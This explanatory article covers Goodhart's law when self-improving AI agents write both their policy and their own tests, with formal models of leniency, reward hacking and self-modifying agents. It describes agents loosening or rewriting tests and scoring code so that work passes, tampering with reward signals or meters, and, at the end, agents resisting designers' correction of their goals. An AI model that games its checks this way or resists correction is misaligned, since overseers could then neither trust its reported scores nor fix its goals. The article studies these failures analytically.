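# Goodhart's law in systems that control both the test and the test-taker

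## What does it mean for a system to control both the test and the test-taker?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once someone uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy in the 1970s, and people now also apply it to exam results, public services and machine learning. In most of these cases, one party sets the measure and another is judged by it. Some AI systems do both, because they improve themselves by rewriting their own code and also write the tests used to decide whether each rewrite was an improvement.

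### One loop, two files

Take an agent (here, a language model that can read, edit and run files) whose job is to get better at Breakout, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. One file, policy.py, holds the rules that move the paddle. A second file, tests.py, holds the checks that tell the agent whether those rules work. Each round goes like this:

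1. The agent reads both files and the results of earlier tests.
2. It writes a new version of both.
3. The new tests run on the new rules and return a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is high, the new pair replaces the old one. If not, the old pair stays.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, built a loop of this kind and ran it for ten rounds at a time, varying the last step. Their unprotected runs accepted every new pair regardless of its score, while in another set of runs a gate used the agent's own tests to decide whether to accept it. The language model's weights don't change, so any improvement is in the two files.

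The *policy*, $\pi$, determines how the system acts, and here it is the paddle rules. The *test*, $T$, assigns a number to a policy. Running $T$ on $\pi$ gives the *self-score*, $V_T(\pi)$, which is the score a system gets from a test that it wrote, chose or ran itself. The pair now in use, $(\pi, T)$, is the *incumbent*, and the proposed replacement, $(\pi', T')$, is the *candidate*. Step 3 therefore produces $V_{T'}(\pi')$, the candidate's score on its own test.

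What anyone wants from this agent is good play in the actual game. That is *true performance*, $Y(\pi)$, and in practice an experimenter has to estimate it, using an evaluation that the agent can neither see nor change. Guo and colleagues averaged the game score over thirty complete episodes, under conditions they hid from the agent, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action instead of obeying the new one. Their definition is

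$$Y_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Score}(\text{Rollout}(\pi; D))]$$

where a rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, $D$ stands for the conditions of real use, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such runs. Where the conditions are obvious, plain $Y(\pi)$ will do.

The *score gap* is the self-score minus true performance, $V_T(\pi) - Y(\pi)$, provided both are on the same scale. In Breakout they aren't, since the self-score has a maximum of 1 and true performance is measured in game points. The gap there appears as a high self-score alongside low or falling true performance. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in several models and games.

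Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose $Y$ is the share of balls that the paddle returns in real play. The incumbent returns 40% of them and scores 0.5 on its own tests, so the score gap is 0.1. The agent rewrites both files, and the candidate scores 0.9. That looks like a large gain. But suppose someone had run the old tests on the new rules and got only 0.4. The rise in the self-score splits into two parts:

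$$V_{T'}(\pi') - V_T(\pi) = \underbrace{[V_T(\pi') - V_T(\pi)]}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{[V_{T'}(\pi') - V_T(\pi')]}_{\text{change in the test}}$$

With these numbers, the policy contributes −0.1 and the test contributes +0.5. If the candidate now returns 30% of balls in real play, the gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.6, even though the loop recorded the round as a success. A *fixed test*, one that the system cannot alter, makes the second bracket zero. The loop lacks this protection because it uses only the total.

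A change in the test isn't suspicious in itself. The old tests may have been poor, and better ones could move the score in either direction. But a high self-score has several possible causes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Guo and colleagues list four: a real improvement, an easier sample of test cases, a narrower metric, or tests that share the policy's mistake. The last can happen without anything resembling cheating. If an agent has overlooked the unreliable controls, it will write paddle rules that ignore them and then tests that ignore them too.

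### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The law is about fifty years older than these agents and began with central banks, as Goodhart recounts in his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to add up the money in an economy, and each country picked the total that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and general turmoil of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals the banks had chosen as targets.

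At a conference in Sydney that July, he offered the general rule that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. He has described the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and has said he never expected people to take it seriously.

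The original observation may prove less than it seems to. Whoever picks the relationship that has looked steadiest has probably picked one that was partly lucky, and that luck runs out whether or not anyone sets a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, sets flukes aside and applies the law to real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when economists collected the data. Controlling the number then disturbs the conditions that sustained the regularity. In the monetary case, McIntyre (2000) points to how easily financial institutions can invent new kinds of asset. Money can move into forms that the official total doesn't count, and the total stops tracking what it used to track.

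The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed something similar independently, and probably earlier, about social indicators, the official statistics that governments use to judge how a programme or service is doing. In his version, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more weight an indicator carries in public decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the activity it was meant to track.

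The version most people know came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination results, and her point was that the more everyone expects a good degree, the less a good degree distinguishes one student from another. The phrasing is not entirely hers, since Hoskin (1996) had already written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and called this the inevitable companion of modern accountability.

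The three statements describe different failures, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about inference. Two quantities that used to move together stop doing so when someone acts on one of them, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's is about people who exploit the number because they have something at stake. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes the two in much this way. Campbell also includes a second harm that Goodhart doesn't mention, which is damage to the activity being measured. Strathern's version leaves out both the statistics and the corruption, which makes it the easiest to apply in other fields but also the least exact. Its phrase "ceases to be" suggests an all-or-nothing change, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote of pressure that grows with use.

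All three apply to the Breakout agent in different ways. The pass rate may once have correlated with good play and then stopped, which is Goodhart's point. Good paddle rules may disappear because they fail a bad test, which is Campbell's second harm. The pass rate cannot show whether the agent has its own interest in the number, as Campbell's officials do.

Manheim and Garrabrant complain that decades of loose use have left the term "Goodhart's law" ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as one that occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its *proxy* to collapse. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. They separate four mechanisms, which involve noise, extreme values, causal interference and adversaries.

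None of these formulations depends on who writes the measure. Goodhart noticed, though, that whoever does the measuring may have a stake in the result. He thinks his law is somewhat broader than the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policymakers change the rules, because authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it. They may adjust their own conduct to do so, or ignore manipulation they can see by the people they regulate. A central bank in that position has a stake in the result, but it still has to deal with banks that it doesn't run and statistics that others can inspect. The Breakout agent, by contrast, has both the test and the test-taker in two files that it controls.

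### Degrees of control over the test

Most systems sit somewhere between a sealed exam and full authority over their own grades. It helps to ask what the system cannot touch.

| The system's control | What stays out of its reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test is fixed | The questions, the marking and the standard | A coding agent attempts SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, under rules that outsiders set |
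| It can influence the examiner | The questions and the official standard, but not the examiner's judgement | A chatbot earns better ratings by flattering the person who rates it |
| It can choose among tests | The contents of each test on offer | In Manheim's example, a pupil takes easier classes and gets higher grades |
| It writes the tests | The rule for accepting a candidate | The Breakout agent edits tests.py, and the program around it decides what to do with the score |
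| It decides what counts as better | Only the facts about how the policy performs in use | The Breakout agent stops rewarding returned balls and rewards smooth paddle movement |

The last two rows differ only slightly. A test file contains the cases to try, the quantity to record and often the threshold for a pass, so whoever writes it decides much of what "better" means. Guo and colleagues mention easier cases, lower thresholds and a focus on local situations as easy ways to get a passing score, and an agent can do all three by editing one file. The designer can narrow the options, for instance by allowing only edits that make the tests stricter or by requiring each candidate to beat a trivial baseline, but the agent still chooses what to test.

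A fixed test can also produce misleading scores. Guo and colleagues point to earlier work in which optimisers exploited fixed proxies, scoring scripts and incomplete specifications. But a flaw in a fixed test stays in place, so someone can find and repair it. Until then, scores from rounds two and nine are at least based on the same questions. When the system writes the test, the flaw can move from round to round, and rising scores may come from different tests.

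### Why build a system like this?

When a good fixed test exists, there is little reason to let the agent judge its own work. Many programming tasks have such a test, because the customer can state in advance which inputs should give which outputs, and the agent either meets that specification or doesn't.

Open-ended tasks have no such statement. Guo and colleagues work on heuristic learning, a term they take from Weng, in which an agent improves a body of software (rules, tests, logs, memory) by repeated trial and error. The agent needs some kind of feedback to discover which edits help. Nobody can list in advance every situation a game controller will meet, let alone every situation an office assistant will meet. Software engineers have long known a version of this difficulty as the oracle problem, in which there is no ready way to tell whether a program's output is right.

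The agent may change its policy in every round, and each change can make the existing tests incomplete. A person who wanted to keep up would have to rewrite the specification after every edit, which is the work a self-improving system is supposed to save. Guo and colleagues say that avoiding this work is the main attraction of leaving the tests to the agent.

The tests also have uses besides judging. If an edit in round six breaks something that worked in round three, a test from round three can catch it. A failed test also shows the agent where to look, which a bare rejection does not. Guo and colleagues keep the self-authored tests even in their proposed remedy, as a tool for debugging and planning the next edit. They object to using those tests alone to decide which version survives.

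Breakout is a slightly odd place to study this because it already has a score. But the score also makes it convenient, since the experimenters can hide it from the agent and see how far the agent's self-score drifts from it. The open-ended tasks that motivate the design usually have no such score.

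## How does Goodhart's law work when the system being measured writes the measure?

All four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish can operate in an ordinary exam, where the candidates have no influence over the questions. When the agent being tested writes the test, some of these mechanisms worsen much more than others.

### The four variants, with a fixed test and an editable one

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus a random error, so the candidate with the highest $M$ probably has a good $G$ and probably also had some luck. Its true value therefore tends to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant, since any inexact measure has it. With a fixed test, a set of paddle rules might come top because the test episodes happened to suit it, but running more episodes reduces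 this kind of luck. This variant gets worse when each candidate brings its own test, because differences in difficulty between tests add a new source of error. More episodes don't reduce that error, since an easy test gives the same high score every time.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a proxy tracks the goal over the observed range, but selection pushes outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Similarly, a fixed Breakout test that uses only slow balls may rank beginners' paddle rules correctly but be useless for ranking rules that must handle fast balls. An editable test could help, because the agent can add fast balls as its policy improves. But the agent can also drop them, and a loop that keeps whatever gets the highest self-score will favour dropping them.

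In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher can raise pupils' marks by drilling them in exam technique, which makes the marks less informative about other skills, or by changing the grades, which involves no learning at all. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second method metric manipulation. A secure fixed test prevents it, but in the Breakout loop it takes only one edit to tests.py, so causal Goodhart is the variant that worsens most. *Tampering* means raising a score by changing the test, the scorer or the record of results instead of the work. An agent can tamper without knowing it.

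*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. The standard story, possibly untrue, is that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler version. Suppose a regulator selects on the measure $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is an error the regulator doesn't care about. An agent that knows this can favour options in which $X$ and its own goal are high together, so that the regulator selects what the agent wants. Write access to the test makes this much easier, because the agent can then choose $X$. But adversarial Goodhart only applies if the agent's goal differs from the designer's. Whether an agent able to reason about changing its own goals would want a corrupted measure is a separate question.

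### Selecting on quality plus leniency

To calculate the regressional case, suppose each candidate edit changes true performance by $q$ and makes the agent's tests easier by $l$, the *leniency*. If the old test was exact, the self-score rises by $s = q + l$, where $q$ comes from the change in the policy and $l$ from the change in the test. Let $q$ and $l$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for $q$ and 3 for $l$. The agent produces ten candidates, and the loop keeps the one with the highest $s$.

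Variances of independent quantities add, so $s$ has variance $1 + 9 = 10$ and standard deviation 3.16. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the score rises by $3.16 \times 1.54 \approx 4.87$. Quality accounts for one tenth of the variance and, because the variables are independent and normal, one tenth of the expected rise. That is about 0.49, and leniency accounts for the other 4.38. If all ten candidates had faced one exact fixed test, only $q$ would have varied, and true performance would have risen by 1.54.

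For the general formula, write $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_l$ for the two standard deviations and $e_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws ($e_{10} \approx 1.54$). The expected quality of a candidate, given its score, is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_l^2}\, s$$

and the winner's expected score is $e_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_l^2}$. Putting the second into the first gives

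$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] = e_n \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_l^2}} = \rho\, e_n \sigma_q, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_l^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and score. With an exact fixed test, real and apparent progress would both be $e_n\sigma_q$. The editable test multiplies real progress by $\rho$ and apparent progress by $1/\rho$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the conditional formula for a fixed scorer with random error, and interprets it as optimisation effort splitting between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. Leniency enters the formula in the same place as noise.

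| Standard deviation of leniency (quality = 1) | Rise in score, best of ten | Rise in true performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed, exact test) | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4.87 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 15.46 | 0.15 |

Anyone who saw only the scores would prefer the bottom row. Trying more candidates doesn't help much. With a leniency spread of 3, a hundred candidates raise true performance by 0.79, about half of what ten candidates achieve with the fixed test. Matching that result would take about a million candidates per round. The score inflation also accumulates, because the winner's easy test becomes the incumbent's test in the next round.

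So far true performance still rises, only slowly. That depends on independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to a goal and an error that are correlated. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected goal rises with the score at the rate

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

They state this for a goal that varies more than the error, which guarantees that $a + c$ is positive. In the leniency example the error varies more, so the sign can flip. Suppose the correlation between quality and leniency is −0.5, perhaps because the agent tends to loosen its tests to get a broken policy through. Then $c = -1.5$, and picking the best of ten raises the score by 4.07 but lowers true performance by 0.29. The loop that made slow progress when quality and leniency were independent now lowers true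 performance every round, and the score would not show the difference.

### Leniency probably isn't normal

When errors are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score still has to come partly from quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied errors with heavy tails, where huge values are uncommon but much less so than under a normal distribution. When the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, top scores are mostly error, and pushing the score further can reduce the goal. They derive a rough warning that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's can be counterproductive. To keep the best one in ten without triggering this warning, the score and the goal would need a correlation of at least about 0.995, compared with 0.32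 in the leniency example.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for best-of-$n$ selection by a fixed scorer, with a goal that has a maximum. If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, the selected candidate's quality approaches that maximum as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off more slowly, quality levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average of a random pick. Even normal errors can make the selected candidate worse than a random pick if they are largest for the worst candidates.

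A test file seems likely to produce the bad kinds of error. One edit that deletes the hardest check, or makes the scoring function always return 1, can raise the score more than any number of real improvements. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also write its least reliable tests for its worst policies. Both points are guesses based on how test files work, and evidence from fixed scorers suggests a milder problem. When Gui and colleagues examined real pools of answers across several subjects, they found few failures at the top of the score range, though all of those were in code generation.

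### Once everyone gets full marks

Real test suites have a maximum score (the Breakout agent's self-score stops at 1), which causes a second problem besides dilution. As each winner brings in an easier test, more of the next round's candidates reach the maximum. Those candidates all have the same score, so the loop has to choose among them at random or by an irrelevant rule, such as taking the newest.

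In the same example, selection weakens as more candidates get full marks. If half of them do and the loop picks one of those at random, the expected gain in true performance drops from 0.49 to about 0.25. If 98% get full marks, it drops to about 0.02. When every candidate gets full marks, the self-score is perfect, but the winner is an average candidate and the expected gain is zero.

From then on, performance changes according to the average effect of the edits. The example assumes this average is zero, which may be optimistic, since most random changes to a working program make it worse. In one experiment in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two language models rewrote the written rules that a customer-service agent follows for an airline and a shop, thirty times, with no score to guide them. The share of 164 test tasks that the agent completed fell from 64.0%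 to 25.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 72.6% to 18.9% with GPT-6.1-Sol.

The rewritten rules had become more like what each model would have written from the topic alone, and had lost many details specific to the business. Restoring those details raised the pass rates to 48.2% and 37.8%. Restoring the other lost items, which the models would have written anyway, left the rates at 23.2% and 19.5%. This isn't Goodhart's law, because the process didn't select on a measure. But tests that everyone passes protect a loop from this kind of drift no better than having no tests.

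### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

The leniency model treats edits as lucky or unlucky draws. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from effort instead. *Reward hacking* means raising a score or reward without achieving what it was meant to measure, and they argue that an agent which responds to an incomplete evaluation will always do some of it. The mathematics comes from an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Wang and Huang adopt five axioms:

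1. The quality of the work has $N$ dimensions, with $N$ at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K < N$.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort, $B$.
5. When the agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, because tools interact.

Let $w_i$ be the importance of dimension $i$ to the designer and $r_i$ the reward that the evaluation attaches to it. A parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the designer's own objective. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had the weight

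$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

A Breakout agent might have two equally important dimensions of quality: accuracy with normal controls, which the tests cover, and accuracy with unreliable controls, which they don't. If every $w_i$ and $r_i$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is one half, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into normal controls and 20% into unreliable ones. The designer would have wanted an even split, which would have given a total value about 5% higher.

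Wang and Huang's first proposition generalises this. For a fixed evaluation, and under the first four axioms, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would choose. It puts in strictly less if both the agent and the designer would give every dimension some effort. The designer always ends up worse off than under the best allocation. This is an equilibrium because the agent has no better allocation by its own effective weights, so the distortion stays until someone changes the evaluation or the agent's motives. The proof also assumes diminishing returns and an agent that behaves as if it maximises a weighted sum, and those assumptions are easier to dispute than the axioms.

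Their second proposition adds the fifth axiom. As an agent gets more tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This follows from the assumptions, but Wang and Huang's further conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit is weaker. It relies on distortion growing as coverage shrinks, which the first proposition doesn't establish. An evaluation that covers very little also diverts very little effort, unless its rewards grow to compensate. In the square-root example, the designer loses about 5% when the evaluation covers half the dimensions, but about 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred.

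So far, we have assumed that the agent cannot affect the evaluation, which Wang and Huang call the *Goodhart regime*. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent moves into a *Campbell regime*, where it uses part of its budget to make the evaluation less effective. While the budget is small, every unit of effort is more useful in production. As the budget grows, returns to production diminish, and at some threshold $B^*$ the agent begins to benefit from diverting effort into degrading the evaluation. This leads to a second conjecture that, just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off than a weaker one.

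Neither conjecture has a full proof. The argument for a threshold requires the net benefit of degrading the evaluation to behave regularly as capability grows, and Wang and Huang haven't shown that it does in general. The basic model also gives the agent no reason to want fewer covered dimensions, since each one adds reward. The conjectured result therefore depends on adding an extra payoff from gaming, which increases with capability.

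Wang and Huang also define the Campbell regime narrowly, as producing outputs that are harder to assess, and explicitly exclude changes to the evaluator's code. The Breakout agent can change that code directly. Their threshold exists because degrading the evaluation takes effort away from production, but editing a test file takes very little effort. If their reasoning applies here, an agent with write access would cross the threshold at a low level of capability, perhaps as soon as it can edit a file competently.

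### What the argument needs

The argument that self-written tests make Goodhart's law worse depends on three premises, each of which can be false: the agent is free to vary the test, the loop selects on the resulting score, and making the test more lenient is easier than improving the work.

*Freedom to vary the test* must mean that leniency differs between candidates in the same contest. Suppose the agent writes one test per round and the loop runs all ten candidates on it. Leniency then adds the same amount to every score, so the choice depends on quality alone and true performance rises by the full 1.54. The reported score may still be inflated, and the shared test may be so easy that every candidate passes, or may repeat the agent's misconceptions. But much of the damage comes from scoring each candidate on its own test, and a designer could stop that while still letting the agent write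 the tests.

Ordinary Goodhart effects can occur even when nobody can change the test. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on fixed but imperfect proxy rewards in small artificial environments, mostly grids and random mazes of states. In 19.3% of their experiments, true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. They explain this geometrically, with each policy as a point in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the solid, and then along that face. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, early movement increases both, but later movement along a face can increase proxy reward while reducing true reward. There is no reason to expect the same 19.3% rate outside these randomly generated environments.

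*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a starker case, again with a fixed test and no adversary. A program can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to earn a point, but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. A gate that compares scores perfectly would accept every update, although a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

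*Selection on the score* fails if the loop accepts every candidate, as it did in the unprotected runs by Guo and colleagues. Then $n = 1$ and $e_1 = 0$ in the formula, so selection raises neither leniency nor quality, and performance again follows the average edit. Such a loop may still contain selection, though, because the agent reads its test results before writing the next version and can drop whatever scored badly before the loop has anything to accept or reject.

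Theitself premise that leniency is easier to achieve than quality is the easiest one to measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) defends a version of it for language models that grade other models' work, arguing that if a signal is learnable and easier to satisfy than the real objective, a strong enough optimiser will tend to satisfy the signal. This claim generalises from building one such system, in which stricter written instructions to the judge brought no progress over four rounds of revision, and the only gain came from forcing the judge to give its output in a set order.

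The result depends on the ratio of $\sigma_l$ to $\sigma_q$, which compares how far a typical edit moves the score through leniency and through quality. If leniency's spread is a third of quality's, the loop retains 95% of the progress that a fixed test would give. This ratio probably rises as the system improves, because easy improvements run out while weakening the test remains as easy as before. Suppose the spread of quality halves to 0.5 and the spread of leniency stays at 3. With a fixed test, progress per round also halves, from 1.54 to 0.77. With the editable test, it falls by about three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.13.

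### Does optimisation need a limit?

If enough optimisation breaks a proxy, one response is to optimise less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation pressure. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, they say, and no written objective captures everything the developer wants, so there is always an error between the proxy and the goal. The results on heavy tails show that some errors make further optimisation harmful. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can check which kind of error a system has or find in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. They therefore want developers to stop optimisation early, with a safety margin, or to cap the model's capacity.

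This argument rests on plausibility, since the theorems cover particular families of distributions and Maier and colleagues describe the harmful case as a plausible default. Their premise also makes their remedy hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a chosen limit falls before the breaking point without knowing where that point is.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023 preprint) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop in true reward, but the rule needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The paper also notes that the rule may stop training while true reward is still rising. The bound is much harder to supply when the agent writes its own test, because the agent's next edit could invalidate a bound established for the current version.

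A limit also helps only where true performance would otherwise eventually fall. In the independent normal example, true performance never falls. Cutting the candidates from ten to two reduces the rise in score from 4.87 to 1.78 and the rise in true performance from 0.49 to 0.18, and nine tenths of the rise in score still comes from leniency.

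## Would a rational self-modifying agent want to corrupt its own measure?

In the leniency calculations, edits made the test easier by chance. An agent that can plan ahead may know which edits would make it easier. Whether it chooses those edits depends on what it maximises.

Suppose an agent makes machine parts and a meter records its output. The agent can make 10 parts, for a reading of 10, or make none and rewrite the meter to read 100. An agent that maximises the future reading will rewrite the meter. It isn't confused, and more intelligence would only make it better at finding the rewrite. An agent that judges both futures by its present goal of producing parts will make the parts. Both agents are rational in the usual sense, since each picks the option that ranks highest by its own standard.

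But the present goal may be a piece of code, in which case the agent has another way to cheat. Suppose the meter is a camera and a program that counts the parts in the picture. The agent can change the program to always return 100, or it can leave the program alone and hold a photograph of 100 parts in front of the camera.

| Option | Future reading | Present program's count of what the camera would see | Parts made |
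|---|---|---|---|
| Make parts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the program | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold up the photograph | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that judges futures by its present program won't rewrite that program, because the present version would count no parts on an empty bench. But it will use the photograph, because the present program gives it full marks. Only an agent that cares about the parts themselves will avoid both. Much of the formal work on this question deals with one form of cheating at a time, and a proof that an agent will avoid one often doesn't rule out the other.

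### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early design for an agent that protects its own standard. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to how well things are going, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about the environment. A proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and tries out pairs of possible rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that making the paired rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the change.

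If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search method. The machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove, which is a serious limit in practice.

The same rule covers the utility function. The machine may replace $u$ only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old $u$. If $u$ counts parts, a new function that always returns 100 will fail this test, because a successor that scores 100 whatever it does would make fewer parts.

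But the typical utility function in *Gödel Machines* doesn't count parts. It is

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $T$ is the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward signal that arrives at time $\tau$. This is a forecast of meter readings. If the machine could prove that some action would fix the reward signal at its maximum, it would have proved that the action raises utility. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms assumes that only external inputs can change the bits that record reward. That would stop the machine from editing the record internally, but not from interfering with whatever sends the input. He also mentions environments in which the best strategy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever. There, he writes, the machine may delete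 most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting.

The proof requirement rules out only changes that are bad by the standard of $u$, even if $u$ is a proxy. In the benchmark that Moser and colleagues constructed, each update raised the score but left the program able to solve fewer tasks. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could correctly prove that each update increased its utility. Better proofs wouldn't help, because the error is in $u$, which the designer chose.

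### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, since its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and its utility function for the next step. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future.

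The agent then needs a way to value a plan, and there are two choices to make. It can score future events with its present utility function or with whichever one it will have by then. It can also assume that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, or recognise that a changed agent will act differently. Write $u_t$ for the utility function at the present step $t$, $h_k$ for everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\pi$ for the present policy. A subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ indicates which policy the agent expects to follow. The three kinds of agent maximise

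$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\pi_{t+2},\dots}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug, so the agent can submit a command that sets its own utility function to a constant 1. To add some invented numbers, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so that an average utility of $x$ per move is worth $10x$ in total. Honest play averages 0.5. An agent that had set its utility to 1 would no longer care which moves it made, and would average 0.1 by the original standard. Counting from the next move, the agents see the choice like this:

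| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of setting utility to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Is indifferent, so it may do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Plays on |

Each type of agent has its own theorem. The hedonistic agent earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ by always choosing the constant function, and no policy can earn more. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving with its new utility function intact. The ignorant agent assumes that it will carry on as before, so it gives a plan the same value with or without a self-modification and is indifferent to damaging itself. The realistic agent, if it starts with an optimal policy, only makes self-modifications that keep its actions optimal by the original utility function. It can still rewrite its code to run faster.

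*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that a realistic agent won't modify its utility function, provided it changes itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops that condition, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues (2016) call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, since these agents maximise the quantity that defines performance. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do and that the original utility function captures what the designer wanted. It also doesn't rule out tampering with the source of the agent's information. In a footnote, they note that a realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

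Preserving the present goal also has a drawback when that goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If it started with a provisional goal that it was meant to refine, it may modify itself to stop refining it.

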